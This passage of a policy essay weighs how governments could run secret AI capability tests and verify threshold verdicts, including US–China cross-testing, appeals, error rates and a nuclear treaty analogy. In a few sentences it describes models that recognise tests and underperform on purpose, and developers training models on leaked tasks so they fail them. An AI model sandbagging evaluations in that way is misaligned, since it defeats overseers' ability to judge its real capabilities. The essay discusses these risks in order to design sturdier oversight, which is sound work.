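CAISI's scores could support a threshold verdict if somebody set a pass mark. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 per cent with a standard error of 2.9 points, so the upper 95 per cent limit is about 44 per cent. Under the cautious decision rule, the model would pass if the mark were 45 per cent, but the result would be inconclusive if it were 42 per cent. The same calculation is impossible for V4 Pro because its score has no published margin of error.

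Even then, the clearance would cover only attackers who made no more effort than CAISI did. CAISI limited each task to a million tokens, counting only part of the input, and did not remove the refusals that Z.ai had trained into the model. AISI wrote that its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get their best performance.

Price is another reason to distrust a comparison at equal token budgets. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. The extra attempts help if V4 Pro succeeds occasionally, but not if it lacks an ability the attack requires.

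CAISI wrote that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it initial access. This is the most useful sentence in any of these reports for a threshold check because it describes a capability rather than a lag, so a government can compare it directly with a threshold written in words.

### Making a secret test more credible

A tester can do several things to earn trust without publishing the whole suite, each of which reveals something different.

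| Measure | What it proves | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the suite, published before the test | The tester did not change the suite after seeing the scores | Nothing useful, if the tester adds random characters first |
| Random sample of tasks, published after the test | Roughly how many tasks in the suite are faulty | The sampled tasks, which the tester must replace |
| Publication of retired tasks | Whether old verdicts were sound | The style of the suite, and any dangerous content |
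| Referee who inspects the full suite | That the tasks fit the threshold and the answer key is right, if people trust the referee | Every task, to one or more extra people |
| Rerun by a second laboratory | That the first laboratory ran and marked the test correctly | Every task, to a second staff and its computers |
| Control models with known scores | That the equipment worked and the suite can tell strong models from weak ones | A hint of how hard the suite is |

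CAISI says it chose its suite in advance, but it published no fingerprint that could prove this, so readers have to take its word. A fingerprint should cover everything that could change the verdict: the tasks, the answers, the marking software, the token limits, the pass mark and the rule for attempts in which the model cheats.

With a single fingerprint, a checker needs the whole suite to verify anything. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the tester reveal one task and prove that it belonged to the suite.

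1. The tester adds random characters to each of the 200 tasks and computes a fingerprint for each.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair, then does the same with the results until only one fingerprint, the root, is left.
3. It publishes the root before the test.
4. To reveal a task later, it publishes the task, its random characters and the eight fingerprints needed to work up from that task to the root. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published root.

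A dishonest tester could publish the roots of several suites and later reveal only the suite that gave the verdict it wanted. Testers should therefore announce only one root for each check, in a dated public record that nobody can edit.

The hash tree also makes random samples trustworthy. The tester can use a public lottery draw, held after the test, to choose which tasks to reveal. If 20 of the 200 tasks are faulty and the draw picks 20, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty task is about 89 per cent. If secret tasks cost as much as the annotated legal contracts mentioned earlier, about $3,900 each, replacing the 20 revealed tasks would cost nearly $80,000.

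A tester can publish harmless tasks, such as programming tasks, once they are retired. But it can never release questions about making a pathogen, however old they are, so only a referee can check those.

A referee who reads the full suite can catch wrong answers and irrelevant tasks, which a fingerprint can't reveal. But if the tasks are classified, the referee needs a security clearance from the government that did the testing, and a Chinese company would have little reason to trust that referee. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping classified material out of any suite that doesn't need it, such as a programming test.

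A second laboratory can rerun the same suite to check the first laboratory's work, or use its own suite to check whether the conclusion depends on one set of tasks. AISI used its own suite in its July comparison, which supports CAISI's finding that V4 Pro is behind but gives a different figure for how far. AISI and CAISI work closely together, so Chinese readers may not consider them independent of each other.

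Reruns are necessary even for public benchmarks. CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The same model scored 24.4 per cent in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference is more than three times that standard error, so the two setups probably differed. If the pass mark had been 23 per cent, the two scores would have led to opposite verdicts. Two laboratories should agree in advance how large a difference they will accept, and investigate anything larger before announcing a verdict.

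Secret government tests are becoming more common, so outside checks matter more. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes an American platform that will grade models on data only NIST provides. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities have begun to build their own benchmark. American developers may therefore one day have the same complaints as DeepSeek.

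Running control models is the easiest measure. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, which showed that it had set up V4 Pro properly for written questions. A hacking test needs its own control, because every model looks harmless on a broken network. CAISI reports that one of the strongest American models completes The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten. If that model failed ten times in a row, the network would almost certainly be broken, since this would happen on a working network in only about one in 10,000 sets of ten attempts.

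The tester should also include a model known to be below the threshold, to show that the suite doesn't fail everything. It can give the models neutral labels so the staff judging doubtful attempts don't know which is Chinese.

### A procedure for disputes

CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 describe no way for a developer to appeal. DeepSeek can download the public benchmarks and rerun them, but it cannot show that a PortBench task is faulty without seeing it.

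A workable procedure would let referees see material that the developer can't. It could fit into 30 days, the longest early access to a model that the 2026 executive order allows the government.

1. **Day 0.** The tester gives the developer the verdict, the total score, the scores of the control models, the fingerprint of the tested weights and all the settings. It adds a few retired tasks with full records of the model's attempts at them. The developer does not see any task still in use.
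2. **Day 5.** The developer files its objections. It might argue that the tester used the wrong file, or that the marking software accepted incomplete solutions. Another government or an independent researcher may also object to a clearance, for example because the harness cut the model off too early.
3. **Day 7.** The tester names one referee, the side that objected names another, and those two choose a third. They work on the tester's premises, take no copies away, and agree not to work for an AI developer for two years.
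4. **Day 20.** The referees recompute the fingerprints, check the settings and read the disputed attempts. They also solve a sample of tasks without seeing the answers.
5. **Day 30.** The tester reruns the model on fresh tasks if the referees ask for it. The referees decide by majority and publish their reasons without describing the tasks.

The referees should look for errors in both directions. Suppose a model completed 33 of 200 tasks, and the limit for clearance was 30. The developer appeals, and the referees find ten faulty tasks. Six of these had counted as completed only because the marking was too lenient. Removing all ten leaves 27 completed tasks out of 190. The same decision rule allows 28 out of 190, so the model now passes.

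But suppose the referees also read a sample of the failed attempts and find three correct solutions that the software had marked wrong. The total rises to 30, and the model again fails the check. If referees examined only successes, a developer's appeal could only lower the score, so they should check at least as many failures as successes, chosen at random.

The developer should not release the model during the appeal, because the burden of proof is on the side that wants it cleared. In the United States this would have to be a voluntary promise, since the executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

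Open-weight developers would also have to publish their weights later than they do now. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights eleven days after the model's launch, which would leave no time for a 30-day appeal. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants an even faster official response, with the Commerce Department publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of the think tank's report, carries an editor's note warning that the report does not represent objective fact. A tester can describe its first results after 72 hours, but if it called them a verdict, it would confirm such suspicions whenever it had to correct a mistake.

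If an appeal overturns the clearance of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, the tester can publish the fingerprint of the weights so that companies can check whether they are running that model. The tester can also ask download sites and hosting companies to remove the model. These steps would reach only some users. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Quantising a model or training it further also changes its fingerprint, so the tester would need to list the fingerprints of common variants.

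The tester should also tell network defenders which ability it had underestimated. A failing verdict that is later overturned does less lasting damage, because the developer can still publish the weights a month late, though it may have lost customers to a competitor in the meantime.

### How long a verdict should stand

A comparison between models applies to the day the testers made it, so it should name the models, give the date and make no claim about the future. A clearance stays valid longer because it depends on a fixed threshold.

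The tester can set the clearance to expire after half the time that the safety margin is expected to last. The clearance then holds even if users improve twice as fast as the tester expected. Clearance based on a quick check like the one on Kimi K3, with no further training and few benchmarks, should expire after three months at most. Without an expiry date, people will keep citing a preliminary result because nobody has published a better one.

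For a hosted model, any change to the weights should end the clearance early, because the tester has not examined the new version. Otherwise the tester should retest the model about a month before the clearance expires, so that users aren't left without a valid verdict. The retest should use newer harnesses and larger budgets. If the clearance expires before the retest is finished, the model's status should change to "unknown", and operators of sensitive systems should stop relying on the old clearance.

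The expiry date is also a good time to retire the tasks behind the verdict and publish the harmless ones. At the price assumed above, replacing 200 tasks every year would cost about 8 per cent of CAISI's budget.

The published verdict should also list every later correction. CAISI updated its Kimi K3 assessment on August 12 without noting on the page what had changed. A complete verdict can be as short as this example: "The model with this fingerprint completed 26 of 200 hacking tasks on December 1, 2026. The limit for clearance was 30. We allowed 50 million tokens per task and did not train the model further. This clearance expires on December 1, 2027."

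## Testing by the other country

CAISI already tests Chinese open-weight models without China's agreement. In cross-testing, the two countries would agree to test each other's models, each using its own private test suite. A rival is unlikely to be lenient with a developer, so its clearance would be more credible than most. But a rival might want to fail a harmless model, and neither country is keen to give the other access to its models or secret tasks.

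### The arrangement step by step

Suppose the United States and China agree that no company may release a model that can take over a company network of 20 machines without human help.

1. The two governments write the threshold in words. They also choose several open-weight models as reference points and agree which of them are above the threshold and which are below.
2. Each government writes its own private suite, runs the reference models on it and sets its pass mark accordingly. It publishes a fingerprint of the tasks, the answers and the pass mark.
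3. A month before a release, the developer's government announces the model and publishes a fingerprint of its weights. It gives the other country's testers access to a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.
4. The visiting testers run their suite. The developer's own government runs its suite too.
5. Each government reports its score and a verdict of clear, inconclusive or not cleared. The company may release the model only if both governments clear it.
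6. If either government disputes a verdict, referees from other countries examine the tasks and the records of the attempts.
7. After the release, both governments check that the public is getting the model they tested.

The agreement also has to set a minimum size for the suites. Small suites give inconclusive results for many harmless models, and under the cautious decision rule an inconclusive result blocks the release. A tester could therefore obstruct its rival without lying, by bringing a small suite.

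The testers' effort needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. With enough further training, a tester might push many harmless models over the threshold. The agreement should therefore specify the type of attacker, for example a criminal group with $1 million to spend, and hold both testers to that budget.

### What a rival wants from the test

A government that tests its own country's models may hope they pass, because it wants its companies to succeed. A rival government has a reason to look for the prompt, harness or training run that brings out the dangerous ability, and no reason to show its tasks to the developer. An engineer who leaves CAISI might well join an American AI company and remember the tasks, but an engineer who leaves a Chinese government institute is much less likely to join one.

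How hard a country tries to get a high score from a rival's model depends on what the score is for. CAISI's 2026 reports measured how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones, so low Chinese scores suited the US government. Limited time and money may explain why CAISI used a low token limit and did not remove the model's refusals when it tested GLM-5.2. But in a threshold check, CAISI would have a motive to remove the refusals and use far more tokens.

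The same motive could lead a rival to report a violation that didn't happen. If the best American models are six months ahead, a false accusation that delays one of them for a month cuts that lead by a sixth. Outsiders would struggle to tell a false accusation from an honest one, because they can't see the benchmark's tasks.

The agreement could discourage this by requiring each government to run its suite on its own country's models, with the same pass mark. A suite that blocked every capable model would then block the tester's own companies too. A dishonest government could get around the rule by leaking the tasks to its own developers, who would train their models to answer them wrongly. Referees might notice, because those models would do unusually badly on their own government's suite and normally on the other country's.

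A rival might also keep quiet about a real danger. The NSA, which sets the American threshold for hacking ability, also spies on foreign networks. If its testers found a way to make a Chinese open-weight model attack a common type of router, they might use the method rather than report it.

The tasks give away secrets. A task about breaking into a particular power station controller suggests that the tester knows of a weakness in it or fears that someone else does. The tester can avoid this by using invented software and publicly known flaws, but a benchmark built this way may miss the most dangerous abilities.

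The testers also learn about the model. Its failures show where it is weak, which helps anyone planning to attack a network that the model defends. Another developer can also train a model on its successful answers.

### What a second tester does to the errors

Suppose each government wrongly fails a harmless model 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A harmless model then passes both tests 81 per cent of the time (0.9²), so the two governments together block 19 per cent of harmless models. If companies submit ten harmless models a year, the governments will block about two of them, with an 88 per cent chance of blocking at least one. A government that treated every wrong block as an act of bad faith would soon leave the agreement.

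In return, fewer dangerous models pass. If each government wrongly clears 20 per cent of them, and the two governments' errors are independent, only 4 per cent will pass both tests (0.2²).

But the errors may not be independent. Suppose one dangerous model in ten has an ability that neither suite covers, such as attacking mobile phone networks when both governments test only attacks on office networks. Such a model always passes both tests. If each government still misses 20 per cent of dangerous models overall, it must miss about 11 per cent of the others. Both then miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11², or about 11 per cent, nearly three times as many as if their errors were independent.

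Other rules for combining the verdicts change the balance. The table assumes that errors on harmless models are independent. In the last row, the third tester has the same error rates as the other two and shares their blind spot.

| Rule | Harmless models blocked | Dangerous models released, independent errors | Dangerous models released, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 10% | 20% | 20% |
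| Either of two can block | 19% | 4% | 11% |
| Both must fail the model to block it | 1% | 36% | 29% |
| Two of three must fail it | 3% | 10% | 13% |

If a false pass is much worse than a false fail, letting either government block a model is the best of these rules, even when the testers share a blind spot. A majority vote of three testers wrongly blocks far fewer harmless models, and it catches almost as many dangerous ones when all three share a blind spot. But the two countries would have to agree on the third tester.

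Testers in the two countries are likely to share blind spots because they read the same research, copy ideas from the same public benchmarks and often use similar harnesses. A model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms could appear to be below the threshold in both countries' tests. The two governments could reduce the overlap by agreeing only on the threshold and letting their testers choose different methods.

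### A joint suite, a neutral body or observers

The two governments could instead write one suite together. They would agree in advance which tasks are fair, and each model would have one score and one pass mark. But both governments would know every task, and either could pass them to its companies. Each government could write half the tasks in secret, but this would help only if the testers reported the scores on the two halves separately. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of the tasks in each half, but its developer has trained it to solve only 20 per cent of those its own government wrote. Its combined score is 40 per cent, so it passes if models must score below 50 per cent.

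A neutral body would have less reason than either country to favour one side. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes evaluation results among the claims a verification system could check. A neutral body would need its own experts, secure computers and secret tasks, and both countries would have to accept its judgement. That looks unlikely at present. In November 2026, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

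Neutral countries are also hard to find. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all have government institutes for AI safety, but all four have joined an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. China might therefore not accept testers from any of these countries as neutral.

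The least intrusive option is for each country to test its own models while observers from the other country watch. The observers could check the fingerprint of the weights, the token budget and the grading, but not whether the developer had seen the tasks months earlier or whether a better prompt would have doubled the score.

| Arrangement | Who knows the tasks | Main reason to doubt a clearance | Main reason to doubt a failure |
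|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-testing | The government that wrote them | Both suites may miss the same ability | The rival may want to delay a competitor |
| Joint suite | Both governments | Developers may have trained on the tasks | Both sides may have overlooked the same faulty tasks |
| Neutral body | The body's staff | The body may lack the money or skill for thorough elicitation | Its staff may favour one country |
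| Self-testing with observers | The developer's government | The tester may want the model to pass | Little, since the tester has no wish to fail it |

A government could combine these arrangements, for example by testing its own models with observers present and allowing cross-testing only for models that score close to the pass mark.

### Who can already test whom

The leading Chinese models have mostly been open-weight, so American and British testers can run even classified tasks on them without anyone in China seeing the tasks. Chinese testers can do the same with American open-weight models such as gpt-oss and Beam. But the strongest American models are hosted, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. A Chinese institute could buy access through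 a reseller, but the reseller might provide a different model.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains about this imbalance. Dong writes that some institutions had full access to Anthropic's Mythos while others had little or none, and that the division followed geopolitical camps more than safety records. According to Dong, Beijing's view is that an evaluation system built around closed American models cannot be separated from the interests of the companies that make them.

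Cross-testing would therefore give China reliable access to the strongest American models, which it does not have now. The United States would mainly gain time. It can already test Chinese open-weight models after their release, but by then nobody can recall them. A fair exchange might give American testers several weeks with a Chinese model before its weights are public, and give Chinese testers supervised access to an American one.

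American companies would worry that the visitors were copying their models. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is cheaper than building the same skills from scratch. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a committee of Congress. These are the companies' own claims about their competitors.

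A thorough test could produce useful training data. Suppose the testers run 200 hacking tasks five times each, and an average attempt takes 200 exchanges between the model and the harness. That would produce 200,000 exchanges, more than the roughly 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. If the testers took the records home, they would have a large collection of a leading model's work on the tasks that worry both governments.

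The two sides could keep the records in a neutral facility, where the testers could read them but not take copies. The testers could still remember what they had read.

The imbalance may shrink if Chinese companies publish the weights of fewer of their best models. Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes many open-weight models, kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private when it released the model in September 2025. But the Chinese government has a diplomatic reason to favour openness, because it is using open models to court other countries (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). If the strongest Chinese models were available only as hosted services, American testers would lose their free access and have to negotiate for access, as Chinese testers do.

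### The 150-kiloton precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear explosions above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty took effect only in 1990, but both countries had promised to respect the limit in the meantime.

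Each country estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismometers far away. A common formula was

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude of the seismic signal and Y is the yield in kilotons. The number b was roughly 0.75. The number a depended on the rock beneath the test site, and this caused a long dispute.

American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the seismic signal. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on older and colder rock that carries the signal better, so a Soviet explosion produced a larger magnitude than an American one of the same yield. If the difference was 0.3 magnitude units and an analyst ignored it, he would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A permitted explosion of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 375.

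American officials corrected for the difference, but experts disagreed about how large the correction should be. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists thought the correction was too small, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the evidence consistent with Soviet compliance.

The two governments then tried measuring each other's explosions at the test sites. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on September 14. The American method used a cable buried close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists calculated the yield from how fast the cable got shorter. The equipment included devices that kept the visitors from learning about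 the bomb's design.

A new protocol in 1990 gave each country the right to measure the yield of the other's tests on site when the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed.

A pass mark can go wrong in the same way as the seismic formula. If American testers set it using American models and a harness suited to those models, it may misjudge Chinese models in either direction. An AI version of the 1988 experiment would be fairly easy to organise. Both countries could run their private suites on the same open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss, and compare verdicts before any dispute arose. Neither would need access to the other's hosted models, and they would reveal only the scores.

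The comparison with nuclear tests fails in several ways, most of which make AI models harder to check. An explosion's yield is a single physical quantity, measured in a unit that political opponents can agree on, but hacking ability has no such unit. The measuring cable still works after the other side has studied it, whereas a developer that has seen the test tasks can train its model to fail them. A model, unlike a bomb, might also behave differently when it is being tested. Finally, people may find ways to get more out of a model after its release, while the result of a nuclear test stays the same.

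Another difference is that the two governments owned the bombs and controlled the sites, while most leading AI models belong to companies, which would have to give a foreign government's testers access.

The treaty limited explosions, but both countries kept much larger bombs in their arsenals. Cross-testing released models would likewise give no information about a stronger model that a government or company kept for its own use.

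### What the existing proposals provide for

The most detailed recent plan for an agreement between the two countries is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. In it, the two countries slow down AI development together. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), they would control the supply of new AI chips, locate about 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move the chips to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The plan's Verification Supplement covers the equipment for monitoring these data centres. This equipment would take one or two years to develop.

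Both countries would also put a ceiling on the capabilities of their models and raise it at the same rate. This ceiling is a moving capability threshold, so someone would have to measure whether a model was above it. In Alexander's account, the auditors check chips and what happens in the data centres, but they have no private benchmark suites and no right to test the other country's models with secret tasks.

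Plan A relies on openness instead. *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends Total Research Transparency, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that leading companies would have to publish their algorithms, so anyone could criticise how a company trained its model. This would help testers choose the right tools and training for a model, but it is awkward for secret benchmarks, because a government would have to keep its tasks out of a system whose main principle is that rivals can see each other's work.

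The plan also lacks a set procedure for settling disputes. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a scene in which Chinese regulators consider a new training method acceptable and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they reach a compromise. The critic objects that countries sign agreements to limit this kind of bargaining, and would hesitate to sign one without a procedure for settling disagreements. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose structure would be better than the current situation, and invited better ideas. Cross-testing with referees could be part of such a procedure, but it would help only with disagreements about what a model can do, not about how much risk to accept.

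According to the same critique, Plan A would ban further advanced open-weight models. The strongest models of both countries would then be hosted, which would remove the asymmetry of access. American testers could no longer test Chinese models at home, as they can now, so both countries would depend on the agreement for access.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing used to train a model and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. The parties would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Inspectors can check the computing limit, which is central to the agreement, by counting chips and estimating the computing used, so it requires no secret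 benchmark tasks. But a limit on computing alone would miss a model that is more capable because of better training methods, and a capability test could catch it.

A proposal for monitoring data centres comes closer to cross-testing. *If you can't trust, then verify* presents a draft by Naci Cankaya that assumes neither country will ever trust the other's chips. Each side uses its own computers, and the two exchange data only through optical fibre. The visiting side records a fingerprint of everything that leaves the data centre. It then picks a random sample of the model's answers, which both sides' computers recompute in a sealed room. If 300 sampled answers all pass, the visitors can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the traffic breaks the rules.

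If a check fails, a neutral third party's computer could examine the files. The author cites the American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

Cankaya designed this scheme to check ordinary use of a model, but both sides could adapt it for a capability test. In the sealed room, the visitors' computer receives a copy of the weights. The visitors could load their private suite onto that computer beforehand and let only a signed verdict leave. This would hide the tasks from the host and the weights from the visitors' staff. Afterwards the computer would hold both sides' secrets, so the two sides would have to destroy its storage together. Cankaya stresses that the scheme still needs a lot of engineering work.

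Lawfare suggests cryptographic methods that would let the two countries prove compliance without revealing private data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that the countries could verify, including that the model running on certain chips has passed certain evaluations. This assumes that those evaluations exist and that both countries accept them.

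Some Chinese scholars also want outside verification. In July 2025, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in Shanghai in signing a statement that called for red lines on AI behaviour that others can verify. Dong proposes testing a model before release for abilities such as writing attack code and spreading dangerous knowledge, and wants the verification to be independent, continuous and jointly designed. She also expects countries to try to evade verification, and notes that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

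Unlike cross-testing, Dong's proposal calls for third parties to run tests that others can replicate. Replicating a test requires its tasks, and once those are available, developers can train on them. A jointly designed suite has the same weakness. As a compromise, the two countries could design the threshold, the rules and the machine together, keep their current tasks private, and publish harmless tasks after use.

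### The talks up to December 2026

Official talks between the two countries are still far from any such testing. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would set up a direct line for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

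On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" at the next meeting, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would tell each other how they test, but Bessent did not propose that either country test the other's models.

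The two countries could still prepare for cross-testing by exchanging practices. They could compare how they set token budgets, when they remove refusals and how they allow for chance. They could also agree on reference models without revealing any tasks. But the more similar their methods become, the more blind spots their test suites will share, so exchanging rules for reporting and deciding would be safer than exchanging ideas for tasks.

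The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, communication had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

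Bessent also reported a more specific agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). It did not appear in any of the written statements after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A rule on military decisions would be harder to check than a capability threshold, because it concerns how armed forces use a model rather than what the model can do.

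American experts disagree about what the dialogue should aim for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The article objects that this treats a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, takes a middle position and recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. This would let engineers start the slow technical work before the governments agree on any limits.

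Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, partly because Beijing was unsure who in Washington it could talk to. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

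On December 3, the six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The published milestones do not include access for Chinese testers to these companies' models.
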